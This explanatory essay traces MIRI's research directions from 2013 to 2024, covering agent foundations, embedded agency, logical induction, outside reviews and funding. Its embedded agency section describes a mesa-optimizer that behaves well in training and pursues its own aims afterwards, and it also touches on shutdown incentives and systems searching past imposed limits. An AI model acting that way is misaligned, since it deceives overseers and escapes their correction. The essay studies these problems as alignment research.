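# What MIRI's changes of research direction from 2018 to 2024 say about agent foundations

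## What is MIRI, and what was its agent foundations research for?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. For years it was the main centre of research on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal or resource-limited agent should reason, make decisions and trust its successors. Its researchers hoped that a theory of this kind would help with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. From 2017 onward the institute moved most of its effort elsewhere, first to a largely unpublished engineering programme and then to policy and public communication. What can be concluded about the theory from those moves depends a good deal on the theory's purpose, which MIRI described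 more narrowly than many of its readers assumed.

### From the Singularity Institute to a mathematics group

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The founders wanted to hasten smarter-than-human AI because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem, which researchers now call alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in clear reasoning and in existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

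In its strategy for 2013, MIRI (2013) announced its present name, less public outreach and a new priority on mathematical research. It chose mathematics partly because many academics reject the assumptions behind arguments over AI strategy, whereas a mathematician can work on a clearly stated problem without caring whether it matters for the fate of the world. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours of its appearing on the institute's blog. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the year produced roughly as much public technical research as all earlier years combined.

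*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, December 2014) set out a formal agenda with three challenges: how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify good goals, and how to make sure the agent helps its programmers fix their mistakes. The third is the problem of corrigibility. In a toy version of it, researchers look for preferences that make an agent shut down when someone presses a button but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press.

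Most of the open questions fell under the first challenge, and Soares and Fallenstein defended that emphasis with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution in which a program searches a tree of every possible continuation by backtracking. No machine can search the full tree, but programmers can use the idea to understand what a practical chess program is approximating and why a shortcut might work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to find a similar idealised solution for general intelligence. They conceded that application has often come before theory in the history of technology. But they argued that this order is unacceptable where errors could kill people, since poorly understood heuristics might be good enough to produce a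 superintelligent system but not good enough to align it.

### Four problem areas, four puzzles

MIRI restated the agenda in 2018 under the name "embedded agency". *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the term through two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, acts on it only through a controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy, the embedded agent, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, and her own choice is one of the facts about it.

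Standard theory describes agents like Alexei, and the purest example is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant wanted to understand Emmy as well as AIXI lets them understand Alexei, and they divided the problem into four areas.

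Decision theory is about what it means for Emmy to choose. The usual method is to work out what each action would lead to and take the one with the best outcome. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and cares only about money. It knows its own source code and that of its universe, which gives it the value of whichever bill it takes. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". If it finds a proof of one in which x is larger than y, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

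This fails, although it looks safe. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the five it gets 5, and if it takes the ten it gets 0". If a proof of P exists, the agent, given enough time, finds it and takes the five. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because logic counts an "if" statement with a false condition as true. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. Löb's theorem, from 1955, says that any such system able to prove "if P is provable, then P" can prove P itself. So a proof of P exists, and the agent finds it and takes the five. Further thought does not correct the error, and a little uncertainty about the hardware often does not either. Demski and Garrabrant use the example to argue that nobody can say precisely what "what would happen if I did otherwise" means for an agent able to predict itself. They do not expect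 real machines to lose five dollars this way.

Embedded world-models is the study of how Emmy can form beliefs about a world too big to fit in her head. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of hypotheses and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. If a hypothesis h starts with probability π(h), the reasoner's total logarithmic prediction error exceeds h's by at most log(1/π(h)). This strong guarantee covers only prediction. The known results about AIXI acting well assume that the true environment is on the list, but an embedded agent cannot store even one complete description of its world. If the true environment is not on the list, the reasoner's beliefs may oscillate forever.

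Self-reference makes the problem worse. If the builders of a road will see a map of it and build so as to prove the map wrong, no accurate map can exist. Researchers are still working out how badly the standard theory fails in such cases. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines the most obvious repair, in which AIXI models its own actions by the same rules as its observations, and points out that people had usually assumed without proof that this repair fails.

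Robust delegation concerns an agent that builds, or turns into, something smarter than itself. The agent cannot check in advance what its successor will do in every situation, because then the successor would be no smarter. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general. The agent would naturally argue that its own reasoning is sound and its successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But a sufficiently powerful formal system that reasons this way becomes inconsistent. MIRI calls this problem the Löbian obstacle. An agent that instead trusts its future self without any grounds can put off a task forever, confident every day that it will do the work tomorrow. People who build a superintelligent AI are in the same position as an agent building a smarter successor, so the area also includes corrigibility and the learning of human values.

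Subsystem alignment concerns problems that arise inside an agent. Engineers often solve a problem by searching a large space for something that works, and a rich enough search may turn up a solution that is itself an optimizer with its own aims, which Demski and Garrabrant call a mesa-optimizer. For example, evolution selects for reproductive fitness, but it produced humans, who want many other things. A mesa-optimizer that understood its situation might behave well during training and pursue its own aims afterwards.

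To see how much testing would rule that out, suppose someone needs a program that only ever prints 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. Among programs of length L that eventually print a 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows like the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. The average delay over all programs of that length does too, because averaging only divides the longest delay by an exponential. Restricting the search to short programs gives some confidence in principle but very little in practice.

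Demski and Garrabrant insist that these are pieces of one problem, and MIRI was already working on most of them. *2018 research plans and predictions* moved logical uncertainty and the study of embedded learning under world-models, and grouped most of MIRI's work on trust in successors, tolerance of error and value learning under robust delegation. Of the four areas, only subsystem alignment was a new category.

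### Deconfusion, and what MIRI promised

None of these puzzles looks like part of a safe AI system. MIRI's reason for solving them anyway was what it called "deconfusion". In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, a post under the name of executive director Nate Soares, MIRI defined this roughly as becoming able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares's example was infinity. At ten, he was confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, as were the best mathematicians of 1700. By twenty he no longer was, because later mathematicians had developed coherent concepts that he could learn without having Georg Cantor's talent.

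MIRI relied most on a comparison with electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many phenomena by following an intuition he could not formalise, and he could pass it on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read that work and compressed it into a few lines of mathematics, which others could then build on quickly. Soares likened MIRI's 2018 research to Faraday's work, calling it at best a kind of rambling that might one day be distilled into something others could use. The history is encouraging about the value of formalisation, but much less so about how long it takes. Soares's other example was Archimedes, who did useful work in calculus thousands of years before anyone made it teachable.

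Solutions to the puzzles were meant to give later developers "an unobstructed view of the problem", not instructions for building an aligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work). Demski and Garrabrant likewise declined to link any one puzzle to a particular disaster. They compared their research to science, and most work in the alignment field to engineering. Soares and Fallenstein had acknowledged in 2014 that the theory might be too idealised to implement.

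In 2016 MIRI wrote that a basic theory of reliable reasoning could make very strong guarantees about advanced AI possible, and that alignment would be much harder without one. AI developers also needed this theory before they built AGI. MIRI could not say when AGI would be built, so the theory could be correct as far as it went and still arrive too late to serve its purpose.

### Logical induction, a success by MIRI's standard

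The result that best shows what MIRI counted as progress concerns uncertainty about mathematics. A person may know exactly which program a computer is running and still not know what it will output, because nobody has done the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) points out that ordinary probability theory does not allow for this uncertainty, because it requires that Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B) whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2 before calculating anything.

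Their replacement is a market in which every mathematical statement has a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Meanwhile, a slow process outputs theorems. The prices count as a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy (one that runs in polynomial time) can make unbounded profit while risking only a bounded amount.

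Under that condition, the market's prices must come to reflect logical conflicts between claims. For example, the claims that a certain program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 cannot both be true. If the market kept pricing such pairs at more than a dollar in total, a trader could repeatedly sell one share of each, pay out at most a dollar and keep the difference. The prices must therefore adjust, and they can do so before anyone has run the programs. The condition also constrains prices for claims that the nth digit of π is a 7, for larger and larger n. Suppose that no fast method predicts the digits. If the market kept charging 20 cents for these shares, anyone who sold them would make a steady profit, since only about one in ten pays out. So the price settles near 10 cents, which matches the probability a sensible person would assign.

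Older arguments for probability theory similarly require that a rational person's beliefs never permit a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Nobody with limited time can meet that standard in mathematics, because someone who has worked out more of the consequences can always find the losing bets. Garrabrant and colleagues relax this standard by considering only bookmakers who must also work quickly. They prove that a computable algorithm satisfies the relaxed standard, that its beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and that it can hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs while avoiding the usual paradoxes.

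Soares saw being able to write the theory down as a greater achievement than any single theorem. A few years earlier, no one at MIRI could say, even in principle, how to assign sane probabilities to unproved mathematical claims, and now they could. MIRI called this a clue about how such reasoning works but did not call it a full answer.

The algorithm wastes computing resources, does not decide what to think about, and shows its good properties only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Soares agreed that machine-learning researchers were not using it and said they were not supposed to. By that standard, the lack of applications is not evidence of failure, but it also means outsiders have little to measure. Soares admitted as much about MIRI's newer research, where claims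 of deconfusion rested mostly on abstract argument, with only weak support from working demonstrations.

### Three lines of work that are easy to confuse

Agent Foundations, with capitals, is the name of MIRI's 2014 research agenda, originally titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. MIRI renamed the agenda in 2016 to distinguish it from a second one, according to a later update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

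That second agenda was *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, or AAMLS (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). It surveyed eight topics for the case in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and descends from the machine-learning methods of the time. One topic was how to teach a system conservative concepts. For example, a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty should assume, without being told, that the cat is not food. MIRI said in *New paper* (2016), the post that introduced the agenda, that it would spend about half of its research time on the new topics.

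According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, an entry in a personal wiki, MIRI cancelled the agenda when two of its authors, Jessica Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, left. By 2018 MIRI was listing any remaining progress on it under "other".

The third line of research began in 2017. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that its senior staff had shortened their timelines, their estimates of how long it will be until someone builds AGI. It also announced exploratory research that MIRI would keep private. This grew into an engineering-heavy programme that ran alongside Agent Foundations and for which MIRI recruited programmers.

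When Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that a project had "largely failed", he meant the 2017 engineering programme, not agent foundations. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) explicitly ties the disappointment to the research directions described in 2018. Still, both lines of research were attempts at deconfusion, which is why Soares told prospective recruits in 2018 that anyone unmoved by logical inductors would probably be unmoved by the new work too. The engineering programme's failure does not invalidate the theorems of agent foundations, but it does bear on MIRI's confidence that its way of choosing problems would produce results in time.

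| Date | Change of course |
|---|---|
| April 2013 | MIRI cuts public outreach and makes mathematical research its priority. |
| December 2014 | It publishes the agenda later named Agent Foundations. |
| July 2016 | It announces AAMLS and assigns it about half of its research time. |
| 2017 | It begins the unpublished, engineering-heavy programme; AAMLS winds down. |
| 2018 | It restates its theory as embedded agency, describes the 2017 programme and stops publishing most results by default. |
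| December 2020 | It reports that the 2017 programme has largely failed and scales it back. |
| 2021–2022 | It searches for new plans and publishes bleak assessments of the field. |
| 2023 | It puts policy and public communication ahead of research. |
| 2024 | It parts with its agent foundations team. |

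## How did MIRI and its funders score the theory before 2019?

For the years 2015 to 2018, MIRI's research leads publicly forecast how much progress each area of its theory would see and later graded the outcome. Over the same period Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with advanced AI among its main concerns, asked outside experts to judge the work before deciding how much to give. MIRI gave its highest grades to its research on logical uncertainty, the uncertainty about mathematics that logical induction addresses. Outside reviewers read several papers on the same subject and were mostly unimpressed.

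### MIRI's forecasts and grades

The scale ran from 1 for "limited" progress, through 3 for "modest", to 5 for "sizable". MIRI explained in its 2017 strategy update that each score reflected the largest technical result in an area, so ten modest results in decision theory would earn the same 3 as one. Nate Soares made the forecasts up to 2017, and Scott Garrabrant, who led the Agent Foundations research, made those for 2018.

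In the table, the number before each arrow is the forecast and the number after it is the grade. The figures up to 2017 and the forecasts for 2018 come from MIRI's research plan for 2018, and the grades for 2018 come from MIRI's review of that year.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-models (includes logical uncertainty) | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 3 → 1 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 2 |
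| Robust delegation (merges the next three rows) | 3 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Vingean reflection (trusting a smarter successor) | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 2 → no grade |
| Error tolerance (includes corrigibility) | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → no grade |
| Value specification (giving a system good goals) | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 → no grade |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 → 2 |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 → 2 |

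World-models got grades of 5, 5, 2 and 1 in successive years, falling from the best grades to a tie for the worst. Decision theory got a 3 for three years and then a 2. Error tolerance and value specification never scored above 2, although they are the areas closest to making a real system correctable and giving it acceptable goals. So by MIRI's own grades, the theory advanced most on how an ideal agent should reason and least on how to make one accept correction.

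The merged row for robust delegation makes the forecasts look better than they were. For 2016 it shows a forecast of 3 and a grade of 4, a miss of one point. But Soares had forecast 1 for Vingean reflection, which was graded 4, and 3 for error tolerance, which was graded 1. He also overestimated value specification by one point. The merged row uses the highest of the three forecasts and the highest of the three grades, which in 2016 belonged to different problems. MIRI pointed this out when it introduced the new categories, and said the episode should count as "multiple prediction failures". In the original five categories, eight of the fifteen forecasts for 2015 to 2017 were exactly right and five were wrong by two points or more.

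MIRI's posts also give different figures for the 2016 world-models forecast. The 2017 strategy update and the 2018 research plan both give 5, which makes the forecast exactly right. MIRI (2018), in its review of 2017, gives 3, which would mean the year went better than forecast. The 3 is probably a copying error, since the earliest of the three posts has 5.

Some of the results behind the later grades are on record. Robust delegation got a 4 in 2017, against a forecast of 1, partly because of progress on the "tiling" problem, which concerns how an agent can trust a successor similar to itself. MIRI also cited clearer thinking about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. In decision theory, the largest public result of 2018 was a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player can examine the other's program but loses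 points for doing so.

World-models scored 1 in 2018 partly because Garrabrant counted a result by MIRI researcher Sam Eisenstat under 2017, when Eisenstat found it, rather than 2018, when the write-up appeared. Garrabrant thought the result was worth a 2. It was a Bayesian solution to one of the basic problems that had driven Eisenstat's colleagues to non-Bayesian tools, and eventually to logical induction. Eisenstat and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also built a Bayesian form of logical induction, using a prior that trusts whatever a logical inductor believes. MIRI called this construction "arguably cheating" and was unsure whether it had any new advantages.

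The people who awarded all these grades also led the research, which weakens the grades as evidence. The grades measure a year's largest result against MIRI's own sense of what is sizable, and don't show how much of the problem remained. The forecasts also depended partly on how researchers would spend their time, which was one reason Soares expected fewer new public results in 2017 than in the two years before.

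Another limit of the 2018 grades is that they cover only published work. More of that year's research stayed private than Garrabrant had expected when he made his forecasts, and MIRI warned readers not to treat the grades as a proxy for its overall progress. The fall from 5 to 1 could therefore mean that the ideas were running out, that researchers had turned to other things, or that MIRI was keeping more of its work private.

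MIRI registered no forecasts for 2019, which ended the series. Its new policy was to keep results private by default, so it had no sensible way to forecast its public output.

### What outside reviewers made of the papers

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review was an unusually thorough outside attempt to judge this kind of research. MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous eighteen months, all in what MIRI calls "highly reliable agent design", the part of its agenda concerned with how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with systems that reason about themselves.

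Each of the four written papers was read by two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, and the advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions. MIRI had not yet written up the fifth result, logical induction, and asked for confidentiality, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it.

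The reviewers had to say how hard it would be for someone else to get the same results, and their answers varied enormously. The best-received paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015), used a computer proof system to reason about programs that check proofs about other programs that check proofs, and so on. The Löbian obstacle prevents such a system from fully verifying itself, but Fallenstein and Kumar showed that it can support any chosen number of layers if the user accepts stronger assumptions for each extra one. The external reviewer, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, and noted that the paper did not apply the method to any actual self-updating program.

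Two advisers who reviewed that paper doubted it mattered for safety. They expected powerful AI to reason heuristically and use logic when it helps, so it might never meet the obstacle Fallenstein and Kumar were trying to get around. One adviser still thought there was room for legitimate disagreement.

The paper that fared worst was by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor. It was about making predictions when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays, as they do when a computation takes a long time to finish. One external reviewer thought an expert could replicate the main ideas in a couple of weeks, and found gaps in the central theorem's proof that looked repairable. The other thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two".

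The most important criticism concerned a third paper, *Inductive Coherence*, which describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements so that they respect logical relations and eventually settle down. One adviser objected that a guarantee about what happens eventually is of little use for safety. A program could meet the paper's standard and still, for now, assign certainty to a false statement, as long as more computing time would correct the error. Conversely, a program that never detects certain patterns could be perfectly safe if its probabilities reflect the right amount of uncertainty. An external reviewer added that the method's running time grows double-exponentially, and suspected that there was no general way to tell how far off the answer would be if the computation stopped early. Logical induction also guarantees good behaviour only in the long run, so much the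 same objection applies to it.

Open Philanthropy reported that reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the Fallenstein and Kumar paper as a notable exception. It said its advisers saw the total output as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on the agenda and, more tentatively, that the agenda had limited potential to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

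Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year instead. MIRI (2016) announced this as its largest grant to date. Open Philanthropy made the grant partly because MIRI had drawn attention to the alignment problem early on and because it hoped MIRI would bring more people into the field. It was also uncertain about the review, because Christiano had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

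### A bad review that MIRI expected

Soares sent Open Philanthropy his predictions before the reviews began, and later published them with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016). He predicted an 8% chance that external reviewers would call the paper on delayed answers "good", and a 20% chance for *Inductive Coherence*. He thought "meh" was the most likely verdict on both. He was less accurate about the Fallenstein and Kumar paper, which he gave only a 10% chance of a good reception, and he had expected no serious technical flaws. Taylor later posted clarifications to fill the gaps in the proof about delayed answers.

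Soares agreed that neither the paper on delayed answers nor *Inductive Coherence* was compelling alone. One gave a method for learning from observed patterns and the other a method for respecting logical relations, but the simplest ways of doing the two were incompatible. Attempts to combine them led to logical induction, which the external reviewers had not seen when they judged the two papers. He also thought that another candidate, on how agents can reason about one another without treating each other as simpler than they are, would have impressed reviewers more than any of the papers they read, though he put its chance of a "good" verdict only somewhere above 40%.

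On running times, Soares replied that even an algorithm that takes double-exponential time is progress, because the existing ideals of reasoning could not be computed at all. He traced the deeper disagreement to two other questions. Compared with Open Philanthropy's advisers, he thought it would be much harder to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and easier for basic research to change which kind of AI arrives first. If he was wrong about both, better theorems would not have made the agenda much more useful.

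Before the reviews began, Eliezer Yudkowsky had gone further and rejected difficulty as a measure of progress. In an email that Soares excerpted, he argued that the techniques that end up in a safe AI will probably have very simple cores, which reviewers will think they could have found themselves. He thought a difficult proof usually meant that MIRI was still "flailing around" in that area. The argument has some force, because many good ideas look obvious afterwards, but it discounts difficulty, which is what outside mathematicians are best placed to judge.

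The advance predictions show that Soares did not invent his explanation to excuse bad reviews. They also make the reviews weaker evidence about progress, since MIRI expected an unenthusiastic reception whether or not it had made progress. Open Philanthropy recorded this warning and said that it knew of no compelling alternative to the reviews, beyond long conversations with MIRI and other safety researchers. This problem does not affect the criticism of long-run guarantees, which concerns what the theorems prove and does not depend on how impressive they are.

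### Dewey's critique and Soares's reply

Open Philanthropy's grant page gave its conclusions about the agenda but left out most of its reasoning. Dewey explained his own reasoning the following year in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017). He understood the research as an attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles, and he accepted much of the case for it. He agreed that standard theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, and that people should be very worried about catastrophe if they had no description of an advanced system that gave grounds for confidence. But he doubted whether MIRI's research would supply that description.

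Dewey put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%. He knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete axiomatic description to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. AIXI was the closest precedent. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but this was a much weaker benefit than MIRI hoped for. He also worried that any approximation simple enough to run might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive.

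He then asked why so few AI researchers had taken up highly reliable agent design. Poor communication was one possible reason, and he believed it was why philosophers had neglected MIRI's decision theory, which he considered a significant advance. But a few philosophers who had studied the decision theory seriously had told him it was good, and he had no comparable endorsement of highly reliable agent design as AI research. Other topics that MIRI had promoted, including corrigibility, had attracted outside researchers, so MIRI's isolation from academia could not easily explain why highly reliable agent design had attracted so few.

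Dewey's third argument was that a rival approach looked better. Christiano and others hoped to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. A system that learned this even approximately would know that its users do not want to be killed or manipulated, and could ask them about harder cases. Dewey also thought that if a lack of basic theory turned out to be dangerous, some early failures would probably reveal the danger in time, though he admitted that some dangers appear only in very capable systems.

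Putting these together, Dewey gave about a 20% chance that a mature version of the theory would significantly help to build aligned AI if researchers did little other alignment work. Accounting for other work lowered his estimate to about 10%. He still wanted some of this research to continue, because few others would fund it and MIRI's staff had a good record of thinking about AI risk. MIRI's size at the time seemed about right to him, and he was ambivalent about paying for it to expand this line of work.

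Soares replied in the comments that Dewey had summarised the case decently, but his own main worry was small early design decisions that become very hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and decades later this was still a major source of security holes. Soares did not expect anyone to prove an AGI safe or free of bugs. He expected a careful team would most likely fail by getting stuck, either unable to build AGI or able to see that its system was misaligned but unable to fix it.

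He also rejected AIXI as the test of whether such theory is useful, arguing that it had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. He thought the basic insights of Claude Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes were better precedents, and hoped that a good account of logical uncertainty would help designers as Bayesian reasoning already helps them in machine learning. These are real examples of useful theory, but successes picked in hindsight are little evidence of how often such projects succeed. When Dewey asked which kinds of failure the research would address, MIRI's side answered that it expected better basic understanding to help with many kinds at once. That is hard to test before someone builds the system.

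One commenter argued that Christiano's approach looked more promising than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his proposals were more concrete and therefore easier to criticise, and that many of their problems would also arise for MIRI. Logical inductors, for example, have reliability problems much like those of ordinary machine learning. Another commenter noted that all four of Open Philanthropy's advisers either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it. Christiano, at least, was familiar with MIRI's approach, because he had started out pursuing it. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) still called MIRI's approach one of the most controversial in AI safety.

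### Why the funding grew anyway

In October 2017, a few months after Dewey's critique, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the previous grant and not far short of the sum Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) called it by far the largest contribution MIRI had ever received. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, and it usually preferred not to cover more than that.

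Open Philanthropy made a large grant to MIRI mainly because of one new review. A machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had read the work on logical induction and was very positive about it. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), the funder had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical research. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

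Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of the research on balance, but it had become more confident that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That view is compatible with Dewey's estimate of 10%, since a funder can reasonably back something that will probably fail if success would be valuable enough. But the new review supported Soares's complaint that the earlier reviewers had seen only pieces of the main result. The review came from one anonymous person, and Open Philanthropy said it would not normally make such a grant to any laboratory on that basis alone.

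In February 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 over two years, this time through the Committee for Effective Altruism Support (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2019). MIRI's funding grew while its public grades fell. Both grants were for general support, so MIRI could spend them on any of its work, and it had already begun its engineering programme when the first one arrived.

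## What did the research programme of 2017 to 2020 attempt, and why did MIRI call it a failure?

The engineering programme these grants helped fund grew out of separate ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Fallenstein had begun its predecessor in about 2015, when nobody at MIRI knew whether her intuitions would lead anywhere. By late 2018, according to MIRI, nobody involved expected the research to "die soon", and some hoped it would eventually lead to ways of tackling every basic problem in aligning an AI that carries out limited tasks. Two years later Soares wrote that it had largely failed. MIRI kept the technical details private, so outsiders know the programme only from general descriptions and remarks by people who worked there.

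### An alternative to gradient descent

The most ambitious published aim was to find "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". Nearly all modern machine learning uses gradient descent to improve a program in small steps. A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, and its developers choose a measure of how badly it performs, called the loss. Gradient descent repeatedly calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size and ∇L(θ) lists the slopes of the loss L(θ) with respect to each weight.

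Suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts y as w times x, and its one training example has x = 2 and y = 6. The loss is (2w − 6)². If w starts at 1, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16, so a step size of 0.05 raises w to 1.8 and cuts the loss to 5.76. The next step raises w to 2.28 and cuts the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring w closer to 3, without anyone having to know the answer in advance. With billions of weights, the same procedure can produce a system that translates languages or plays Go, without anyone having to know how the system does it.

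Gradient descent selects for low loss, and many different internal procedures can achieve low loss on the same examples, so developers do not know which procedure they have trained. MIRI feared that developers could reach AGI this way and then find they had built a mesa-optimizer with aims they had never chosen. It wanted a method of optimisation that its designers could understand and direct from the start. The method had to apply as broadly as gradient descent, but it did not have to be as fast or as easy to use as modern machine learning. Soares acknowledged that many ways of attempting this were "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", and warned that the algorithms MIRI was studying would not soon be able to sort pictures of cats.

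One reader in *On MIRI’s new research directions*, an online discussion of the announcement, wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. MIRI had described the properties it wanted from such a method but not how the method might work.

### Readable thinking and harder test problems

MIRI also wanted to find parts of cognition that could be "very transparent as cognition". Early AI researchers mostly wrote knowledge into their programs by hand, as symbols and rules, an approach now called GOFAI ("good old-fashioned AI"). Such rules are easy to read but work poorly given the variety of the real world. A neural network spreads its information over many numbers, none of which needs to mean anything by itself. MIRI wanted to avoid going back to GOFAI without entirely abandoning this "subsymbolic" kind of processing.

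Transparency in MIRI's sense requires understanding what a system is trying to do. Someone with a copy of a neural network can look up every weight and follow every multiplication without learning this. They would also need concepts that connect the arithmetic to things like plans and beliefs, and Soares thought many of those concepts did not exist yet.

Soares's example was the difference between thinking about a game and thinking about the world. Deep Blue and AlphaGo beat the best human players at chess and Go, but they reason only about a board, so nobody needs to worry that they will take over the world, even on implausibly powerful computers. Some of the difficulties of alignment seem to start only when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say exactly what that means. It cannot mean that the system's hypotheses include the true universe, because ancient humans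 reasoned well without knowing that physical equations describe it. A hunter-gatherer who believes the forest is full of spirits still has a model of reality in some sense that a chess program does not. *Embedded Agency* raises the same question about Emmy's beliefs.

The remaining theme was to experiment on alignment problems "deeper" than any that researchers had yet put into a computer environment. MIRI did not list these problems, but it told possible recruits that the work might shed light on whether there is a loophole-free way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. Such a limit could let developers give a system a task without the risk that it searches hard enough to find a disastrous way of doing it. Loopholes would matter because a capable system might do the extra searching somewhere the limit did not cover.

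MIRI chose not to work on making existing AI systems more robust, although progress there is much easier to measure. It believed that even after major advances in robustness, an AGI built on similar principles would still be too opaque to align.

### Why Haskell, and why engineers

In all these lines of work, researchers built software to test their intuitions, and tools to repeat the tests quickly. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and often thought about it in terms of type theory. MIRI said it made this choice because it wanted to use high-level theoretical abstractions to reason coherently about the systems it was building.

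Every expression in Haskell has a type, such as "number" or "list of words", and the computer checks that the types fit together before the program runs. A function's type shows whether it only computes an answer or can also do something else, such as change a file. A programmer can therefore rely on a function without reading all its code, much as a mathematician can use a theorem without rechecking its proof.

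Type theory, the mathematics behind such languages, can express much more. With "dependent" types, a type can include a value, as in "list of n numbers". The type of a function that joins a list of m numbers to a list of n can then specify that the result has m + n numbers, and the computer will reject any version that might lose one. Types can also serve as logical statements, and programs as their proofs. A function from A to B turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so it proves that A implies B. Haskell supports only part of this, and its types cannot serve as reliable proofs, because a program that runs forever can have any type. But MIRI (2019) told potential recruits that experience with dependent types would be useful. These ideas also suit people who had spent years on the Löbian obstacle, which concerns what one formal system can prove about another.

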